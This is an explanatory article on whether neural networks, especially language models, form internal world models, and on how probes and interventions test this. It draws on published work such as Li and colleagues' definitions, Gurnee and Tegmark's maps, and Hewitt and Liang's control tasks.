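# World models inside neural networks: whether they form and how well they can be interpreted

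## Layers, activations and latent spaces

A neural network is a computer program that uses long chains of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. A training process, rather than engineers, determines how the program computes these numbers, and nobody knows in advance what most of them stand for, if they stand for anything.

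Researchers disagree about whether activations contain a model of the world behind the data, such as the board position that a list of moves produces or the disease that causes a set of test results. They also disagree about whether people could read such a model reliably if it existed. Both questions matter to a hospital that wants to rely on a diagnostic system and to an engineer who lets a network steer a machine, because a good test score does not show how the system will behave in untested cases.

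### Training by prediction

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that set how strongly each value in the network affects the values after it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare them to knobs. Training begins with random weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and reduces the difference to one number, the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of squared differences, E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an actual output and d the desired one. For each weight w, the program calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight went up slightly. It then changes the weight in the opposite direction by a small step, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size. Backpropagation, the procedure in the 1986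 paper, calculates all the slopes in one backward pass, starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. In practice, engineers do this for a small batch of examples at a time, repeat until the average error stops falling, and then test the network on examples that were not used in training.

A language model can be trained without human labellers because existing text supplies the right answers. The training program hides a word, often the next one, and has the network assign a probability to every candidate. The error depends only on the probability assigned to the hidden word, not on what the text is about, and it falls as that probability rises.

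### From layers to points in a space

A layer is one stage of the computation. Each unit in the layer multiplies the numbers from the previous stage by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum z and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The function's output is the unit's activation, and the list of a layer's activations is its activation vector.

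Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and several thousand locate a point in a space that nobody can picture but where distance and direction keep their ordinary definitions. The latent space of a layer is the space of all activation vectors the layer can produce, so every input corresponds to a point in it. Nearby points tend to have similar effects on everything the network computes afterwards. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) gives the example that if the words "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have almost the same vector, most of what the network has learned about one carries over to the other.

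Training moves these points. Photographs of a white wolf and a Samoyed, a wolf-like white dog, can be nearly identical pixel by pixel if the animals are in the same pose, while two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can have little in common. A flat cut through the space of pixels therefore can't separate the wolves from the Samoyeds. LeCun and colleagues describe the layers as distorting the space step by step until the last layer can separate the categories with a flat cut.

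"Deep" means only that a network has many layers between input and output. In 2015 LeCun and colleagues had 5 to 20 in mind. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of language models, has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168, so even one vector per layer comes to about 437,000 numbers for each word or piece of a word. It has 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton believe depth helps because each layer can combine the features of the one before in many different ways. They point out that deep networks often do better on new cases than shallow ones with the same number of weights.

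A network has too many weights to set by hand, but the main obstacle is that the training data specify only the inputs and the correct outputs, not what the layers between them should compute. Rumelhart and colleagues showed this with a very small network. They wrote two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form "Colin has aunt" followed by a name. The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so the coding of "Colin" didn't indicate his nationality or generation. The people's units fed into six hidden units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. The network also completed the four facts that the researchers had held back.

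Four test cases are very few, and the researchers identified the units' roles by looking at the weights. Still, this is a clear example of a network learning useful internal quantities that nobody had asked for, and the network is small enough to check by eye. Anthropic's own language models perform billions of computations for every word, and *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes their learned strategies as inscrutable to the developers.

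### The transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The layers then update each token's vector, which is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, scores how well the other available tokens match it, and brings in a mixture of their contents weighted by those scores. In models that predict the next word, only earlier tokens are available. The second part, a small network called an MLP, processes each token separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their outputs back to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

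Because the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where whatever one layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it. Later layers have to get their information from the stream, so it is the natural place to look for a model of the world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that real transformers also rescale the stream and apply several non-linear steps, which this description omits. Much of the close study of transformers has also used toy versions, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns may differ from full-sized models in training objective and data as well as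 in size.

### Probe and intervention

One way to study activations is to measure them with a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activation vector. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without changing it. They trained a probe after each of 16 blocks of layers in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, to name the object in the picture. A probe trained on the raw pixels got 99% of images wrong. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first to 31% after the last.

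No layer can add information about the picture that was not in the pixels, but a layer can make that information easier to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing a photograph of a lion beside the same photograph as a page of computer code. Both contain the same information, but a person can recognise the lion only in the photograph. A probe measures how much a simple classifier can extract from a layer. It does not show that training made the information easy to extract. On a network for handwritten digits, probes on untrained layers brought the error down from 8% to 2%, because random mixing of the pixels happens to help.

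The other operation is to change the activations and see what follows. An invented example shows how the two fit together. Suppose a network predicts the next word in short stories about a door that people keep opening and closing. At the end of one story, some layer has the activation vector h = (2, −1, 3). A researcher has already trained a probe on many other stories, labelled by whether the door was open at the end, and the probe's weights came out as w = (1, 2, 1). To apply the probe she takes the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

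2×1 + (−1)×2 + 3×1 = 3

A result above zero means "open". To get a probability, she can pass the result, z, through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), as *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) does with its probes. Here the probability is about 0.95.

Now she interrupts the run at this layer and subtracts w from h, which leaves (1, −3, 2). The probe's sum becomes 1 − 6 + 2 = −3, the probability drops to about 0.05, and the answer flips to "closed". This kind of edit is called an intervention. The arithmetic guarantees the flip, so she gets evidence only by letting the remaining layers run on the edited vector. Suppose the story breaks off at "So Ana", and before the edit the network predicted "entered" as the next word. If it now predicts "knocked", the later layers were using what the probe measured. If it still predicts "entered", the probe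 could read the fact from h, but changing it in this way at this layer made no difference to the output.

Which edit she makes also matters. Changing only the last number from 3 to −1 also flips the probe's output (2 − 2 − 1 = −1), but it moves the vector to a different place, possibly one that no real story would produce. Infinitely many edits flip the output, and the network may respond differently to each. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* includes the choice of edit in its definition of a circuit, a small set of internal variables that is enough to reproduce a behaviour "under specified interventions".

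The same procedure applies to real language models, though their vectors are longer and the facts less clear-cut. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites Tigges and colleagues (2023), who edited the residual stream to switch a model's output between positive and negative sentiment. Edits in the middle layers worked best, which the primer treats as preliminary evidence that sentiment is most prominent there.

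### Parrots or models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known sceptical view of what researchers should expect to find with these tools. They argued that a language model's training data contain only form, not meaning. (Bender (2024) defines form as things like marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language.) On their account, a language model stitches together word sequences according to how they combined in its training data, the resulting text is not grounded in "any model of the world", and readers supply its coherence. They also cited experiments in which careful changes to the test questions removed superficial cues that models of that period had been exploiting.

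The opposing view is that the same training should push networks towards representing the process that produced the data, because training favours whatever lowers the error. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can only learn surface statistics in the strictest sense: which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". These statistics are of limited use in predicting a record of a board game, where the next move depends on where all the pieces are. A network that keeps track of the pieces will predict better than one that doesn't. However, a large enough collection of narrow rules might lower the error just as well.

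Experiments on activations cannot resolve part of this disagreement. If meaning requires a link to things outside language, as in Bender's definition, then a hidden unit that tracks generation in a family tree still does not refer to any actual grandmother. Whether activations represent the state of the thing described is a separate question, and it does not follow in general that a network given only form has no model of the world. Rumelhart and colleagues' network also received only arbitrary codes for names, yet it recovered the generations. But its data covered a closed world of 24 people, so it gives little idea of what a network learns from internet text.

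Some researchers therefore generate the training text themselves, so that they know exactly what hidden structure produced it. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), for example, uses texts from an artificial grammar, each with a hidden tree of symbols above the visible words. To look for those symbols, it trains a separate linear probe at each depth of the transformer and each stage of its training.

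### From Craik to the present

The idea that a thinking system carries a model of its surroundings is older than artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought predicts events by translating something external into symbols, working on the symbols, and translating the result back. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine whose pulleys and levers add up oscillations of different frequencies so that the total follows the water level at a given place. The machine shares what Craik called a relation-structure with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time, even though it looks nothing like the sea. An animal with a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of its own possible actions could try things out in its head before risking them.

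Craik's definition is fairly permissive. He wrote that any working model differs from the original and so must break down somewhere. An error in a network's supposed model therefore does not show that the network has no model. It is also more useful to ask in which respects the network matches the original, and where the match stops, than to ask whether it has a model. But unlike Kelvin's machine, whose designer knew what each pulley was for, a trained network has no designer who can explain its parts.

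Early AI programmers wrote world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* begins its history with SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that used such a model to answer questions about blocks on a tabletop. These models did not scale to messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that the world is its own best model. Deep learning revived the idea because networks could build internal approximations of their training environments without anyone writing them. When language models did things nobody had trained them for, such as playing the board game Othello, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah attributed this to a small-scale model in Craik's sense. Quanta Magazine was more skeptical and described what the networks learn as "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb that need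 not agree with one another.

The same revival includes a second ambition, easily confused with the first, which is to build world models deliberately. Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all hold that AI systems need them. Some laboratories are adding video and simulations to the training data, while LeCun is changing the architecture. Evidence about a system designed to simulate an environment does not automatically apply to a language model that may have learned a simulation while training to predict text, or the reverse.

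## What counts as a world model

People who build simulators and people who look inside language models both use the term "world model" but have not agreed on its meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition. *WorldFoundry* (2026), which proposes shared infrastructure for building such systems, treats the lack of one as a basic obstacle to research. Without a shared definition, according to the survey, researchers may call a video generator a world model because its clips look realistic, even if it can't predict what an action would do, and may consider a small network that does support planning not general enough.

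### A state that a simple function can recover

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the most exact definition of a world model for studying what a trained network contains. The definition relates the world to the network's activations through a simplified description of the world.

Call the world W. An observation function, α, turns the world into the network's input, X. The network computes an output, Y, and the definition splits this computation at some layer: f₁ turns X into the activations Z, and f₂ turns Z into Y. The world model is a space M of simplified descriptions, with two functions leading into it. The function φ₁ goes straight from the world to its description, and g reads a description off the activations. Z contains the world model M if the two routes agree for every state w of the world:

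φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise she could pick any g and make the equation hold by defining φ₁ to match its output. A very complicated g would also leave it unclear whether the network or g had computed the result. Researchers usually choose a linear function for g, like the probe in the story about the door. It is harder to say which descriptions of the real world are simple, because nobody can write the real world down as a mathematical object. Li and colleagues settle for descriptions that a person can understand, and acknowledge that this criterion is vague. They also accept approximate agreement, since networks rarely compute anything perfectly.

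*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a unit that became known as the sentiment neuron. The researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next character. The network reads one character at a time and carries forward the values of 4,096 units. They then trained a linear classifier on those values to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and noticed that it relied almost entirely on one unit. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

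In the definition's terms, W is the world in which people write reviews, including their feelings, and α is the process of writing and collecting them. X is the text, Z is the 4,096 activations, and Y is the prediction of the next character. M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller's quick judgement serves as φ₁, and g returns the value of a single unit.

### Conditions against trivial cases

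The equation alone is too weak a test. If a simple function can already read the sentiment from the text, we learn nothing about what f₁ does by finding it in Z. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function of X gives the same result as g. Whether the sentiment neuron passes depends on what "comparably simple" means. A function that reads one character of the review can't match the neuron, but a classifier based on short phrases, which Radford and colleagues list for comparison, scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, so the neuron's advantage over it is tiny. Counts of which words occur together can likewise contain rough maps. If X and Z differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues also suggest replacing f₁ with a random function and checking whether a simple function can still recover M.

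The output can make a finding trivial too. A network trained to label sentiment has to represent sentiment somewhere before its last step. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no comparably simple function of the output Y recovers it. The term doesn't refer to how suddenly the model appears in training. Alain and Bengio's probes looked for the same label that ResNet-50 was trained to output, so what they found was not emergent. The sentiment neuron meets this criterion much better because its network predicts the next character, which can be the same whatever the sentiment. After the letters "th", for example, the network will probably predict "e" whether the reviewer is delighted or furious.

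Neither condition shows that the network uses what the probe found. In a layer with thousands of units, some linear function will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, used or not. A *causal* world model must therefore predict some aspect of the output, A. Let h be a function that extracts this aspect from Y. The condition is that some function φ₂ from M to A satisfies

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

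and that the aspect actually varies from input to input. Li and colleagues recommend checking the equation on activations that no real input would produce, which means intervening.

Radford and colleagues had done such an experiment. They held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive when the value was 1, and all of them contained negative sentences when it was −1. Some of the reviews generated at −1 also contained positive sentences. One begins by praising a "great little item", then complains about attaching it to a crib. The researchers suggest that these positive sentences may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

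This is good evidence that the neuron influences the text, but it doesn't measure how much. Li and colleagues say that the fixed values were zero and one and that human labellers judged the results. The 2017 paper, however, gives the values as −1 and 1, and it prints random samples without reporting a labelling study. Li and colleagues also mention a 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest that questions the neuron's role in prediction, but they consider that paper's results unclear.

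A world model is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output, so that φ₂ maps M to the full output Y. Sentiment is far from complete, because the next character also depends on spelling, grammar and the product under review. With a causally complete model, researchers could describe everything after the chosen layer as a function of M and predict the result of any edit. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find one inside ChatGPT, but they think it may be possible for artificial tasks such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face.

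Finally, a world model may work only in some settings. It is *local* if the equations hold for only a subset of the states in W. Li and colleagues speculate that local world models are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems. The review network had a narrow range. When Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on its activations to judge Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. They suspected that the network, trained on product reviews, had not learned to represent things like hospitality and atmosphere.

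### Transition rules, behaviour and "what if" questions

Nothing so far requires a network to predict what will happen next in the world. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to obtain rewards, that is the whole purpose of a world model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the usual three parts as probability distributions:

- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the next state given the present state and action
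- p(oₜ | sₜ), what the agent observes given the state
- p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), the reward given the state and action

An agent with these can try out a plan without acting. This is the dynamics sense of "world model", whereas Li and colleagues define the state sense. The agent usually can't observe the full state, so it also needs a belief about which state it is in and a way to update that belief, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains. Engineers can check the transition rule by comparing the latent states it predicts with those computed from later observations.

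A system can satisfy the dynamics sense and fail the other. Li and colleagues point out that the systems reinforcement-learning researchers call world models correspond to the whole network f in their scheme, and need not contain any M that a simple function can recover. A network could predict the next state very well from activations that nobody can interpret.

Another approach is to judge only the network's outputs, not its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. They say a network recovers such a world if, after every valid sequence of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. They prove that this is equivalent to getting the set of valid next moves exactly right every time.

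A model can predict valid moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a valid move in over 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different positions should eventually allow different ones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) instead treats the model as a learning algorithm and examines how it learns new tasks.

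In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas (2024) compares models by the questions people can answer with them and the work it takes to get the answers, rather than treating a system as simply having or lacking a model. A map of the solar system can show how many Earths would fit inside Jupiter's red spot, but not where Jupiter will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. But its gears have today's orbits built in, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places unless somebody takes it apart. A full simulation of gravity can show this, but it takes much more computation and preparation.

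Andreas places language models, when they generate text in the ordinary way, between maps and orreries. He mentions an intervention that makes a model name Sundar Pichai as the head of Apple without changing who it says runs Google. He compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a stored fact even if that fact is not part of a coherent model.

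In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell summarises a blog post by Andreas on the same spectrum, which places a table of memorised answers below the map. She adds that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and that it is unclear what reads it inside a brain or a machine. The causal condition partly addresses this problem by requiring the later layers to respond to the state, but it doesn't explain how they do so.

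### A lookup table, a vacuum cleaner and a pendulum

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, so there are fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, and a program could store a perfect reply to each. Li and colleagues use a similar table, which predicts the next board, to argue that perfect accuracy is not enough for a world model. Under the definition of Vafa and colleagues, a table qualifies if it lists every legal move after every sequence, because it then recovers the game completely, but not if it lists only the best reply, which rules out legal but weak moves.

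The table can satisfy the state definition. Suppose Z has one entry for each stored sequence, with a 1 at the matching row and 0 everywhere else. A linear function can assign any board to any row, so it can recover the board perfectly. If the table also gives the same reply for every sequence that leads to the same board, the board determines the reply, and the causal condition holds too.

The requirement that a world model be *learned* excludes the table. It also makes tic-tac-toe a poor test of whether networks learn to track a board. Pieces in tic-tac-toe never move, so a square holds a cross exactly when the first player has chosen it, and a linear function can compute this from the list of moves. This would be true of any network that receives the moves in that form, even an untrained one. Othello is a better test because later moves flip earlier discs. The standard practice of testing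 probes on held-out data also helps exclude the table, since a probe trained on half its rows could not predict the boards for the other half.

In reinforcement learning, a table that gives the next board for every board and move is a correct transition rule. *OpenWorldLib* warns, however, that many tasks fit the three distributions without serving the purpose of a world model. The table comes last on Andreas's spectrum because it cannot answer any question its programmer did not anticipate, such as how to play on a board with sixteen squares.

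Li and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. W is a real living room, a camera supplies X, and M is the robot's simplified state on a floor plan. If a simple function recovers that state from the activations, and the state is enough to determine how the robot moves, the network has a causal world model. The model is probably also learned, because the position is hard to read from raw pixels with a linear function, and emergent, because a command such as "turn left" could be right in many places.

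A floor plan with the robot's position marked on it is still not a world model in the dynamics sense, because it can't alone predict where the robot will be after driving forward for two seconds or what will happen when it pushes a chair. This matters a great deal for a robot vacuum cleaner that has to compare several routes before it sets off, but hardly at all for one that reacts to its present position.

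A less obvious difficulty comes from a theorem about dynamical systems by the mathematician Floris Takens, which Li and colleagues cite. Suppose that n numbers describe a system's state, a fixed smooth rule updates them at each step, and an observer records just one number per step. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smoothly distorted but complete copy of the state. Two numbers, angle and speed, describe a swinging pendulum, so five successive readings of the angle are enough. The rough reason is that the readings include the angle, and the differences between them show the speed.

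Suppose that someone trains a network to predict the next reading and finds the pendulum's full state in its activations, although nobody supplied the speed. The network need not have discovered the state, because the window already contained it. But not every such finding is trivial, since the theorem guarantees only a distorted copy, and the network may have transformed that copy into a form that a linear probe can read. To find out, a researcher has to run the same kind of probe on the raw window, as the *learned* condition requires.

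### Objections to the state definition

Many people would expect a world model to make predictions. The Shanghai laboratory's paper holds that it should let an agent predict how its actions would change the environment. Li and colleagues don't dispute the value of this, but they leave out actions on purpose. They want a minimal definition that experimenters can already test, as a foundation for a later one that joins states, actions and results. This seems reasonable as long as nobody treats evidence that a network represents states as evidence that it plans. *Beyond World Models* (2025) uses case studies to argue that even a system that tracks both states and transitions can fall short of human understanding.

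The complaint that "simple" means whatever the researcher chooses is harder to answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this choice matters. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to identify parts of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could reproduce only by memorising it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising words.

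In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test in which researchers replace part of a network's activations with those from a different input and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. A mapping specifies which part of the activations corresponds to which step of the algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, if the mapping can be any reversible function, it can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match between an algorithm for a simple grammar task and untrained language models with random weights. Interventions therefore do not make up for an unrestricted choice of mapping.

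Allowing only linear functions prevents this, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. A linear probe could miss it, so a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Li and colleagues fix the class of functions in advance and use comparable classes for the input, the activations and the output, with random functions as an extra control. This doesn't settle which class is right, but it makes a claim such as "a linear function recovers the board from this layer, and no linear function recovers it from the moves" specific enough for other people to check.

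### Claims that need separate evidence

Evidence for one claim in this table may not settle any of the others, and each claim holds only for the range of inputs that researchers have tested.

| Claim about a network | Evidence that would support it | What can look like that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read the state out of the activations | A simple probe, fixed in advance, recovers the state in new cases | A flexible probe that learned the task by itself |
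| The network made the state readable (learned) | The same kind of probe fails on the raw input and on a random network | An input that already contains the state, such as a window of pendulum readings |
| The task did not demand the state (emergent) | No comparably simple function recovers it from the output | A probe for the very label the network was trained to give |
| The network uses the state (causal) | Changing the state in the activations changes the output as predicted | An edit that disrupts the activations in some other way |
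| The state determines the whole output (causally complete) | The state alone predicts every output, including after edits | Accurate predictions of one aspect, such as sentiment |
| The network has a rule for how actions change the state | It predicts the results of actions it has not seen in that situation | Realistic predictions of what usually happens |
| The model is coherent | Different routes to one state lead to the same continuations, and related facts change together | Nearly perfect prediction of the next step |
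| The model is abstract | The same representation works when the wording or setting changes | Separate representations that happen to give the same answers |
| A human explanation of the model is faithful | The explanation predicts the effects of new interventions | A mapping so flexible that it would fit any network |

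## Information that can be read out of activations

A fact about the world is decodable from a network if a simple probe can predict it in new cases. Most claims that language models represent places, dates or emotions rest on such tests, as did the first claims about networks that play Othello and chess. Decodability is weaker evidence of a world model than it sounds, because a probe can succeed for several unrelated reasons.

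### Fitting and testing a probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Their procedure is typical:

1. They chose a layer and a position in the text. They ran each place name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole name.
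2. They paired each saved vector, h, with the true latitude and longitude of the place.
3. They fitted a linear probe to some of the pairs. For each coordinate y, the fitting program looks for the weights w that minimise Σ(y − w·h)² + λΣw². The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the examples.
4. They tested the probe on names they had left out of the fitting, and repeated everything for every layer.

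Researchers usually report the result as R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score means the probe did worse than guessing the average.

Testing probes on new examples is important because they can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes 591 small nonlinear probes that fitted their training examples from language models almost perfectly. On new examples, 426 of them had the right answer among their top ten guesses less than a tenth of the time.

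### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names and headlines. For the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, they report these R² scores at 60% of the model's depth:

| What the probe predicts | Examples | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
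| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probes, which had 256 hidden units, scored only slightly higher than the linear ones, so a linear function can recover most of the information that they can. Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were higher for larger models. Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens there lowered them.

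Gurnee and Tegmark noted that their map could be misleading. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then assign "in Peru" a latitude of about −10, do the same for every other country, and put each town at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but all the coordinates would come from the probe.

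To test whether the model itself had learned the geography, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geography, and described the maps as ingredients of a world model, not a complete one.

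### Spatial relations in a sentence

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a Llama 3.2 model's activations encode spatial relations described in a sentence, such as a cup being above or below a book. Linear and nonlinear probes both identified the relations almost perfectly. The vector for "below" was roughly the reverse of the vector for "above", and the vector for "left" was roughly at right angles to both.

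If these vectors combined by addition, the vector for "above and right" would point the same way as the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the full latent space, the two were 67 degrees apart. They came within about 7 degrees only after the researchers projected them onto the few directions along which the vectors varied most. A probe could also achieve the high accuracy simply by detecting the word "above", because the sentences name the relation.

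*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on spatial relations that the text does not state. For example, a model reads that A is left of B and B is above C, and must work out where A is relative to C. The best linear probe for relative position reached an R² of 0.38. In another task, the model reads a starting point and a list of moves, and the best probe for the final position reached 0.46. No probe for the direction an object faces after several turns did better than guessing the average. The models were small and from 2024, so larger and newer models may do better. Still, the drop from almost perfect scores suggests that much of the earlier success came from the wording.

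### Two simulators of Atari games

Networks trained to simulate an environment might give clearer results than language models, which learn about space only as a by-product. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such networks, IRIS and DIAMOND, which predict the next screens of an Atari game. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 codes and uses a transformer to predict the codes that follow. DIAMOND starts from noise and removes it step by step to produce the next screen. Its network narrows to a bottleneck in the middle and then widens again.

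The game's own memory supplied the true positions of the ball and paddle for 10,000 screens per game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the best layer of each network gave these R² scores:

| Fact | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
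| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the result for the ball is informative here, since the paddle position and the score can already be read from the raw pixels. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes did much better on the ball, reaching 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

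IRIS's transformer contributed very little to these scores. In Breakout, a probe could read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 before the transformer had processed the input. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly handles change over time, which probes on single screens cannot measure. If so, the scores provide little evidence about world models in the dynamics sense, even though both networks are simulators.

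Zhang concludes from the small gaps between the scores of linear and nonlinear probes that both networks store the game's state in an approximately linear form. This is true of their best layers, but in one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91. Someone using only linear probes would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded that position.

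### Probes that memorise

The main objection to all of these results is that a probe is itself a trained model, so it can find something the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang correct for this by measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 2,000 sentences about 40 towns and wants to know whether a language model represents which towns are on the coast. She trains two probes on the model's activations for 1,500 of the sentences and tests them on the other 500, which mention the same towns. The linear probe gets 450 right (90%), and a probe with a hidden layer gets 465 right (93%).

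She then flips a coin for each town, relabels the towns "coastal" or "inland" to match, and fits both probes again. The language model can't represent coin flips that happened after its training, so a probe can do better than chance only by recognising each town and memorising its label. The linear probe now gets 310 right (62%), while the probe with a hidden layer gets 455 right (91%). Selectivity is 28 points for the linear probe and 2 points for the probe with a hidden layer, so the latter's higher score on the real task gives almost no evidence about the model.

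The same correction can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang's probes were 0.6 percentage points more accurate at identifying parts of speech from the first layer than from the second. But selectivity was higher in the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points, with almost no loss of accuracy.

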